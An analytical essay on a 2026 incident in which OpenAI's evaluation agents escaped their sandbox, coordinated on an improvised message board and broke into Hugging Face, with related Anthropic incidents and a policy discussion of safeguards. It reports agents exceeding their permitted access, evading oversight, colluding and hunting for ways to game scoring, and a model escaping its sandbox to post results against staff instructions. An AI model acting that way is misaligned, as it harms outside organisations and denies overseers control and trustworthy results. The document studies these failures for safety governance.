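Most of what outsiders know about the events inside OpenAI comes from its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In the spring, OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning. Many of the tasks gave agents no internet access and no way to communicate with each other. Some of these tasks were accidentally impossible because they required files that existed only online.

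On May 12 an agent left a note in a shared service that supplied software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. Starting the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. By May 26 agents had also found a way onto the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say which team this was or whom it told.

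A month later, on June 27, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an evaluation that used ExploitGym, the set of hacking exercises. They recognized that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

OpenAI does not explain this advice. One possible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so a network scan that would cause alarm in an ordinary office can look like a sign that the model is trying hard. The responders may also have known only part of what had happened. Agents had taken administrator control of the package service the day before, but OpenAI describes its staff finding evidence of this only in July.

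Late on July 4, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. The next day, responders found the administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they knew about and rebuilt the service. On July 6, they reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. This was quick, careful work by the usual standards of computer security.

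The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. On-call responders had identified the board only eight days earlier. The rebuild happened to erase the agents' messages, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

Early on July 8, agents were on the internet again, and by the end of the day they had a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, when Hugging Face locked them out. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

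OpenAI's own alert came on July 19 and concerned its research network, where agents were still active. At first, nobody connected it with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert, and in the meantime agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. On July 20, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack on its systems, and this overlap linked the two investigations. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

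### What the July 5 responders lacked

OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to stop the agents before July 11: the sighting in late May, the alert on June 27 and the break-in they found on July 5. Constantin's summary combines the first two by saying that the company saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. In OpenAI's account, the decision to let an evaluation continue came a month after the sighting, and nothing indicates that the same people were involved. The distinction matters because a single bad decision needs a different remedy from a failure to pass a warning between groups.

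The July 5 response resembles how NASA's managers treated foam damage as something to repair between flights. To a security engineer, the event was a server break-in, and the remedy was to close the hole and rebuild. An alignment researcher would have worried more that agents with separate tasks were cooperating against their restrictions, because they would probably try again through another hole. Both interpretations of the logs would have been right, but the information needed what Carlile calls translation, and nobody in charge on July 5 seems to have been in a position to provide it.

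OpenAI has similarly concluded that such behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that responding to it can take people from several specialist teams. It has since written new rules on escalation. OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while a shorter post published the same day says they "should have".

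In March's simulation, the lone dissenter gives up a correct belief before the organization adopts it. In this incident, there is no sign that the people who had seen the message board changed their minds about it, but their knowledge did not reach the people who approved the restart.

### Safeguards in products and in research

OpenAI had stronger safeguards than the ones its agents got past in July, but it used them elsewhere, in part deliberately. In its first statement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026), the company explained that it runs this evaluation without production classifiers in order to estimate a model's maximum cyber capability. A classifier that blocked every hacking attempt would make a dangerous model look harmless, and OpenAI might then release it with too little protection.

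| Safeguard | Where OpenAI used it before the incident | In the July evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests | Standard service to customers | Off, to measure full capability |
| System prompts that encourage the model to stay within bounds | Codex | Shorter, generic prompts |
| A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen | Codex, in a mode OpenAI recommends | Not used |
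| Monitoring of the model's written reasoning | Most internal coding use and many training runs | Not used |

Some agents also had far larger reasoning budgets than any customer can get, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. With the other safeguards missing, safety depended almost entirely on the sandbox's isolation. OpenAI had tested that isolation, but not against agents that could find unknown flaws in the surrounding software and share what they found.

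The need to measure capability justifies only some of the gaps in the table. Classifiers change what a model does, so they would distort the result. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning and alerts a person does not affect the result unless someone stops the run. An instruction that names the systems a model must not touch does not affect it either, at least if the test measures how well the model attacks the permitted ones.

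OpenAI says monitoring was lacking because the company had historically concentrated more on internal coding use than on research. This made sense if a coding agent could change the company's software while an agent in a sandbox could reach nothing important. But by late May, some staff had seen evidence against the assumption about sandboxes. OpenAI also says its monitors covered many of its large training runs, but does not say whether these included the runs in which the message board first appeared.

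### OpenAI's tests after the fact

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its assigned task during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate can drop more than 100-fold when the model has ChatGPT's production system prompt and harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. According to the technical report, the rate can similarly fall below 1% of the baseline for Codex. In other trials, the automatic reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

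These results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments. It does not give the baseline rate, the number of runs or the name of the model it tested, and "can drop" may describe the best case. OpenAI had stopped all use of the main research model by July 25, so the figures may come from a different one.

Even if the 100-fold reduction is accurate, it is hard to estimate how much it would reduce harm. About 700 agents took part in the attack, so a reduction of that size would leave about seven. Seven agents might still have succeeded, since a single agent found both the exposed Hugging Face credentials and the first way to read private files. They might also have failed, because most of the agents relied on discoveries that others had posted.

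OpenAI also says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. During its investigation, the company tuned its monitoring to catch kinds of behavior it already knew had occurred, which probably makes the monitor look more effective than it would have been. An alert also helps only if people act on it. On June 27, a tool raised an alarm, and responders investigated and correctly described much of what was happening, but the evaluation continued.

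### What METR and Redwood found

Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when it began. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers.

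OpenAI first said that the agents were after the test's solutions, but the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent must retrieve secret text that proves it broke into the target. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary for Redwood, says that within four hours agents had a universal way to cheat. But the agents' written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject an answer they had not earned.

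OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the secret text on the first evening and passed. The days of hacking that followed could not have improved their scores. The incident was a research failure as well as a security failure, because the evaluation would have counted cheating as skill. Closer supervision would have protected Hugging Face and given OpenAI a more accurate measurement.

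Impossible tasks played a large part in the incident. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, or 22%, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Researchers usually treat a few broken questions in a test as a nuisance that lowers everyone's score, but here they gave very persistent agents with days to work a reason to look for a way around the test.

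Many of the agents that joined the attack wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task, and some called it unethical. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. With tens of thousands of agents, a restriction that most of them ignore is poor protection, even if some respect it.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and agreed on seven questions with the researchers. The researchers did not examine the earlier training, the effectiveness of the safeguards or OpenAI's own response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they marked. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

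Wijk and colleagues spent most of those credits on GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used to read transcripts far too long for three people to get through. The model made mistakes, and the researchers suspected that its descriptions of the agents were too charitable. Some agents in the attack had run on the same model. The researchers also acknowledged that, while drafting the report, they had considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stood by their conclusions.

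No outsider has therefore checked the account of who knew what at OpenAI between May and July. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning (*OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, 2026). This is a serious omission for an organizational question. OpenAI needs to correct a technical belief if the June 27 responders thought the sandbox would hold, but better information would not have helped them if they doubted it and felt unable to interrupt a colleague's experiment.

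### Anthropic and its contractor

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic began the search on July 23, stopped all such evaluations that day, and had found three incidents by July 24. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models, told to break into fictional companies, got into the systems of three real organizations.

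In the most serious case, a fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, where it captured the company's credentials. In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

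The contractor Irregular had built the test environment. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies left the connection open. Neither knew until Anthropic's review. As with Bing in 2023, each company may have relied on the other to check. Either could have tested the connection before starting by trying to reach a public website from inside the environment.

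The prompt made things worse by falsely stating that Claude had no internet access, so any company it could reach appeared to be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early in its reasoning that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then reasoned its way back to the view that everything was simulated. Engineers probably regarded the statement about internet access as harmless background, but it removed one of the model's reasons to stop.

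These incidents were rare enough that a casual check could miss them. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the problem in six. Someone who read the transcripts of 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. A company needs automated searches to find events this uncommon, and staff have to decide in advance what to search for.

Anthropic emphasized that it had found the incidents through its own proactive review. A congressional letter published by Rep. Casar's office was less favorable, pointing out that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, and that the review began two days after OpenAI's announcement. Both accounts are accurate, and together they suggest that one developer's disclosure can do more to find hazards at another developer than that developer's own routine monitoring.

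Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. A separate case makes that harder to accept as a full explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misunderstanding about the connection could not have caused those actions.

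| | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it became public | July 2026 | July 2026 | August 2026 |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents found a way around | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Production cyber safeguards | Off | Off | Off |
| Main model | Internal research model | Three models, one of them internal | Mythos 5 |

Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added a test in which the environment is misconfigured and the task has no permitted solution, much like the situation OpenAI's agents faced.

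Cyber safeguards were off in all three cases, but this alone does not prove much, because developers turn them off for nearly all tests of this kind and most runs end harmlessly. With them off, a test environment needs other strong protection. Safeguards can also be missing outside cyber evaluations. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations with Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

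Nobody has a reliable count of such incidents. Fortune reported more than 100 across leading developers, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*. SGGP reported that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, says the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but made only 27 cases public. These totals may count different things, and a near miss inside a sandbox is much less serious than an attack on another company.

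### Was weak discipline the cause?

Weak operational discipline in OpenAI's research better explains why the agents had so many chances to cheat than why they took them. With change control and clear authority to stop work, staff would probably have halted the evaluation on June 27, or kept it off in July until someone understood the agents' communication. But these measures would not have made the agents less inclined to cheat, and other causes may have mattered as much as weak discipline.

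An alternative explanation, that OpenAI was unlucky with its software, accounts for only part of the incident. Agents exploited several flaws that nobody had reported, and a company can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about. Without those flaws the agents would probably not have reached Hugging Face. But they started the first message board without exploiting a flaw, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials that let them write to the package service. By July 7 the company also knew that agents had found a previously unknown flaw in that service. It was reasonable to expect another, yet the evaluations restarted with a rebuilt copy of the same software. At Anthropic, Claude got onto the internet without exploiting any flaw.

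Training better explains why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to its research model and found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks as the run went on. Training rewarded this probing when it led to a correct answer. By the end of the run, agents also shared data with each other without permission much more often. OpenAI had been trying to make the model persistent and good at working with other agents, and both qualities made the attack more effective.

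Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors blamed the scoring in the July test. According to Financiarul, they found that an agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or got caught cheating. Suppose a task is impossible to complete honestly, but cheating earns a point 1% of the time. If admitting defeat and getting caught both score zero, cheating earns 0.01 points on average and honesty earns nothing. If getting caught loses a point, cheating averages −0.98 points. An evaluation does not itself change a model, so the scoring matters mainly if OpenAI's training tasks used a similar method.

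An experiment at Anthropic supports the link with training more directly. Financiarul reports that researchers repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting known loopholes, and the model then became more likely to break rules in new simulations. In one cyber exercise, it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the answers. OpenAI's evidence is weaker because it is a correlation within one training run. According to The Decoder, METR had called for independent investigators to trace misbehavior to specific training, but that question was outside the scope of the August investigation.

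Poor training and poor discipline are also hard to separate here. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open. If staff had stopped those runs after the sighting in late May, training would have had fewer opportunities to reward the behavior. Nobody has measured how much difference this would have made.

The remaining explanation is that no one could have expected agents to be so capable. Sam Altman said a member of the security team told him they had never seen anything like it in their career, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). One of the outside investigators was also surprised by the attack and called it a major warning shot in a post for Planned Obsolescence, a blog about advanced AI. An attack in which hundreds of agents divided up the work does seem to have been new.

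Agents had already escaped the sandbox by then, reaching the internet in May and taking over an internal service in June. OpenAI was running the evaluation because it did not know how good they were at hacking. A researcher who does not know how capable a model is has reason to assume that it may be able to escape its sandbox. Chemists at Texas Tech worked with small amounts of new explosives for the same reason, when they followed their professors' rule.

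Altman called the incident a complete mistake but defended OpenAI's strategy of releasing models gradually, because some risks appear only when people use a system in the real world. That argument can justify a cautious release, but it does not apply to the research model, which nobody decided to expose to the real world. Altman said OpenAI responded in part by temporarily moving a quarter of its product engineers to safety work.

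California's lawsuit depends partly on whether the attack was foreseeable. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that it was, because OpenAI ran models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed and poorly supervised environment, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. Altman rejects that description. A court may have to establish what the people who approved the July 7 restart had heard about the events of May and June, because OpenAI has not published that information.

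## Where exploratory norms should give way to operational discipline

Before July 2026, OpenAI had stronger safeguards for the coding agents its customers used than for the experiment that led to the Hugging Face break-in. That made sense if serious risk begins when customers get a model. But a developer could require operational discipline earlier, and companies and legislators have tried several starting points.

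Under a release rule, operational discipline begins when the public can use a model. Under an access rule, it begins when a model can act on systems outside its test environment, such as a website or a company's code. Under a capability rule, it begins when a model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability. Under a hazard rule, it begins whenever an activity could cause serious harm, whatever its purpose. These names are shorthand, and most policies mix the rules.

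### How each rule can fail

The release rule has practical advantages. A flawed product does more harm as more people use it, and a launch is public, so outsiders can check whether a company first did what it had promised. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a version of the rule in July 2026. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, an industry-funded body would test the most capable models for cyber, biological and deception risks up to 30 days before release. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

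The rule is weak because it doesn't cover anything that happens before launch. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the Hugging Face break-in to a new airplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers. Researchers also work with model variants that lack the usual guardrails, and a dishonest employee could misuse these variants or an intruder could steal them. A strict release rule may add to these risks, because a company can avoid it by keeping its best model for internal use.

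An access rule is based on the route by which a model could reach a victim. Engineers can look for that route by listing the model's network connections and passwords, without knowing how capable the model is. But they tend to list only the access they meant to give. OpenAI's sandbox had flaws nobody knew about, and Anthropic and its contractor each believed that a connection was closed when it was open. The rule also doesn't cover harm that passes through a person, since a chatbot with no tools can still encourage someone's delusions or explain how to make a poison.

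With a capability rule, a developer can concentrate on the few models that could do the most damage and leave other experiments alone. METR has drafted a sample policy for companies whose models are well behind the most advanced ones. Under it, a company would keep testing for dangerous abilities and adopt strong safeguards before its models acquire those abilities.

The rule depends on good measurements, which are hard to get. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) points out that developers have not rigorously justified their numerical thresholds, and that several models together might cause a catastrophe. Testing one agent would reveal little about what hundreds can do when they share discoveries, as they did in July. The rule can also miss harm that needs no unusual ability, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

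A hazard rule sets precautions according to what could go wrong, as biosafety levels do for microbes, so an experiment gets the same protection as a product that could do the same damage. The rule works only if someone recognizes the hazard, and the owners of T2 Laboratories never did. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that any list of worrying scenarios will be incomplete, because a system so unlike people may do things nobody could have expected. A nervous company could make the opposite mistake and treat every experiment as hazardous, requiring researchers to get approval even to train a toy model.

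### Five activities under each rule

The table shows when each rule would require full operational discipline, assuming that the small model runs in isolation and that engineers intend the evaluation's sandbox to block the internet.

| Activity | Release rule | Access rule | Capability rule | Hazard rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment on a small model | No | No | No | No, basic precautions are enough |
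| Cyber evaluation with safeguards off | No | No, if staff trust the sandbox | Only if staff already know the model is above the threshold | Yes |
| Internal coding agent | No | Yes | Only above the threshold | Yes, in proportion to its access |
| Limited preview | Depends on the definition of release | Yes, if the model has tools | Only above the threshold | Yes, in proportion to its access and users |
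| Public release | Yes | Yes, if the model has tools | Only above the threshold | Yes, in proportion to its access and users |

The cyber evaluation shows most clearly how the rules differ. In July 2026, OpenAI had no plan to release its main research model, relied on the sandbox, and was running the evaluation to find out how capable its models were. A company following a release, access or capability rule could have run the same test with few precautions.

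A rule that takes effect at release is hard to apply to a limited preview because the model reaches people gradually. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, and notes that it has many types and degrees. By that definition, an internal coding agent is already deployed. Two companies that promise to run safety tests "before deployment" could mean dates months apart.

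The hazard rule's good results in the table depend partly on the assumption that people recognize each hazard. Asking what the model could do if its sandbox failed makes them more likely to do so. A small model that sorts pictures could do almost nothing, while hundreds of agents instructed to hack, with no classifiers to stop them, could attack someone else's computers. Staff can answer the question without estimating how likely the sandbox is to fail, an estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic and Anthropic's contractor all got wrong.

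To apply a hazard rule, staff still need to know what a model can do, what it can access and who will use it, so the other three rules remain useful as reminders to repeat the assessment. If a researcher gave the small picture-sorting model a live password, for example, the new access would be a reason to reassess the experiment, even though nobody planned to release the model.

### What the developers' own rules require

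Most company policies began as rules tied to model capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such policies, the first dating from September 2023. It found that the policies set conditions for halting development as well as deployment, and that developers typically plan evaluations during training, before deployment, and after deployment.

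OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability. The "Critical" requirements that affected Astra apply during development, even if OpenAI never plans to deploy the model. An online commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed this version's attention to misaligned models inside the company but criticized the sections on safeguards for not specifying how sure OpenAI must be that they work.

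In August 2026 OpenAI added requirements that depend on access and the type of work. OpenAI said it now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After deciding that Astra might be at the Critical level, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It also applied its strictest security to all cyber-related work, regardless of the model.

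OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, goes further. It proposes requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Safety cases usually support a decision to deploy a system, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them that way. OpenAI would require the argument during training, before developers know what the model will be able to do.

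The argument has to cover the model's training, its containment and the monitoring of its behavior. In the fullest account of the procedure, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 卜 explains that someone outside the group that wrote the argument must write a dissent report. This person looks for holes in the argument and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to reply. A research executive, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the run.

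The individual veto partly addresses a weakness in OpenAI's organization, where the main safety teams report to the head of research. Formally, the head of safety can now stop a run without persuading anyone more senior, but may still find it hard to use the veto against their own boss, especially a second time.

If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI must also have a plan for pausing every affected run when someone finds a new problem, such as a security flaw, that could invalidate the safety case. On July 7, OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. Under the new guidelines, staff would have had to explain why the sandbox was still safe, and the person writing the dissent report would have had a reason to ask what the agents had been doing there.

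The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure the guidelines would be enough but thought fully implementing them would be a great improvement.

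Outsiders have since begun to test some of the claims a safety case would depend on. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine claims including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert oversight, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Both claims are more useful than a general statement that training is safe, because Apollo could find either one false.

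By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. It also trained frontier models without live internet access, regardless of an experiment's purpose.

Anthropic's written policy on pausing has moved in a different direction from its practice. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it now considers whether a competitor is close behind. But in August it said publicly that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It later disabled live web access for its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced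 AI models*. A company can evidently pause without having promised to, but outsiders cannot count on it to do so again.

### What the law covers

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act contains two exemptions for research. One covers AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The exemptions depend on purpose and timing, so they come closest to a release rule.

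The exemptions spare a university laboratory from following product rules for every experiment, but they are a poor guide to how dangerous a system is. A research model that its developer never intends to sell may stay outside the Act however dangerous it is. The Act can cover an internal coding agent, because its definition of putting a system into service includes a company's own use. Real-world testing is a harder case. OpenAI's agents acted on real computers in July, but the company had not meant to test them there, and the exemption's wording does not clearly address an experiment that reaches outside systems by accident.

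California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

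SB 53 has high thresholds, however. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in that exposes five customer datasets is probably far below that threshold. A developer could therefore assess catastrophic risk carefully and still give little attention to the kind of accident that happened in July.

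OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it follows California's law and the European code of practice. The framework's risk assessments apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases", to models it uses internally. With internal use, the concern is that a model might get around oversight. The company says some of its other internal practices go beyond what the law requires.

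The main proposals for new law still base requirements on release or capability. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, written for OpenAI in September, Lehane (2026) says Congress should adopt mandatory national safety rules based on capability. Under a voluntary arrangement with the White House, developers are to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. To prevent a repeat of July's events, a government would also need to know about dangerous experiments on models that nobody plans to release.

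### Slower discovery

Researchers who object that controls slow them down are right. With OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead, a team with a fixed budget could do only about 83% as many runs as before (1/1.2). OpenAI's two-week pause in August and 11-day stop in the autumn also delayed its most advanced projects by about 25 days, or 7% of a year. Many smaller projects waited longer while engineers moved them to more secure systems.

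Isolation is difficult because so many people need to change the systems involved. *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site InfoCom, relays an anonymous OpenAI security engineer's written explanation that thousands of researchers build, alter and test training environments, and that the training needs many different tools and resources. Adler had warned that cutting AI data centers off from the internet would in effect mean moving the research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere.

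OpenAI found a less drastic solution than moving researchers to Iowa. It gave models a stored copy of part of the web, in which they can still learn to search, browse and use applications. A model that attacks a copied website harms nobody. TechCentral.ie reports that complete isolation is still not feasible because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. Models trained this way also cannot practice on pages that OpenAI has not copied, which somewhat limits research.

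Work on controls can also produce discoveries, and so count as exploration in March's sense. OpenAI assigned teams of its best hacking models to attack its own research environment. The models found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding from the monitors, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). But they did find previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines, and a hidden channel through which agents on supposedly separate machines could communicate. OpenAI contributed fixes to Linux and other widely used software.

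The objection also assumes that weak controls protect curiosity, when their purpose may be to keep a release on schedule. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, based on New York Times reporting, describes two employees who warned executives months before the July attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. In that case OpenAI had combined the loose rules of research with product deadlines. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes such concerns seriously.

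Competition is a better reason to worry about delay. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers to players who would all be better off slowing down, but who each gain by continuing whatever the others do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay for OpenAI that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He also wrote that OpenAI would hold back on its own when necessary, but that broader action was needed.

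OpenAI later proposed that developers agree on thresholds and show that their safeguards work before passing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal does not specify the exact thresholds. The case for a common rule is much stronger for long pauses than for ordinary precautions. A company that stops for six months may lose its lead, but one that keeps its test agents off the internet loses much less and also avoids the damage an accident would cause.

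### Research that needs a safeguard switched off

Safety researchers sometimes need a model to misbehave. They turn off classifiers to measure hacking ability, and they may train a small model to deceive people so they can test a method of detecting deception. If the company banned all such work, it would know less about the hazards of its products.

When researchers switch off a model's classifiers, other safeguards can take their place. For example, IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so research teams do not have to build their own. A researcher can therefore study a model without classifiers while another team can still stop it.

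OpenAI also moved safety and alignment projects to its more secure systems before moving other research. This was a sensible response to the objection, because the controls would otherwise have delayed work that might reduce the need for them.

Some experiments are harder to protect because more realistic conditions can improve the evidence and increase the danger. A researcher may want to know whether a model behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching, but the model may never believe that if the company tells its models about its monitors. A stored copy of the web may also look artificial enough for a model to recognize the test. A researcher who wants more realism should have to explain what it would reveal and start with a less capable model.

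### What early release can teach

Developers have long argued that they learn about safety by releasing models gradually, an approach called iterative deployment. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) credited this approach with improving its safety methods. A developer that waits for perfect tests may release a far more powerful model without first learning how people use a weaker one.

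OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) contains one of the best examples. OpenAI let some staff use an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one case, while working on a public contest, it found a better way to train a small language model. Staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub.

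OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed this kind of behavior. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, because steps that look harmless individually can be harmful together. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access.

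This is good evidence for limited, monitored use, but much weaker evidence for a wide release. OpenAI could learn from the failures because few people had access and it could withdraw the model quickly. But some effects were permanent. Staff soon took down the GitHub post, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The post did little harm because it leaked a clever training method, but a leaked password or a working attack on a bank would have been just as impossible to take back.

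OpenAI published this account on July 20, the day its staff found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack. The company had learned from internal use that persistent models look for ways out of sandboxes, and had built a monitor in response. But it was not using such a monitor in the cyber evaluation, where models had more freedom and a reason to attack. OpenAI had drawn the right lesson from early use but applied it only in the part of the company where the problem had appeared.

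Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares AI with the airplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of accidents, regulation and better engineering. It adds that people who fear a permanent loss of control regard AI as the first technology that is too dangerous to learn about this way. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning, makes a less extreme argument. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he thinks that once agents act by themselves, it is a mistake to rely on solving problems as they appear. He wants AI companies to copy the redundant protections of nuclear plants and busy airports.

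Early release may work better for safety rules. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that research alone could take decades to produce mature methods for managing AI risk. He recommends that companies adopt rough commitments now, find out what goes wrong and revise them often. He would judge a company partly by whether it lists the open questions in its policy and eventually answers them. OpenAI's September guidelines fit this approach well. A rough rule can still let an accident happen, so a company should revise it after near misses, before someone gets hurt.

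### Thresholds noticed too late

A capability rule often takes effect late, because people usually learn that a model has crossed a threshold by testing it afterwards. Suppose a model's score on a hacking test rises by 5 points a week during training. Staff test it every four weeks and need another week to analyze the results. If the score is just below the limit at one test, it could be about 25 points over by the time staff have analyzed the next one. To avoid this, staff would need to act when the score comes within 25 points of the limit, or within 50 points if the model improves twice as fast.

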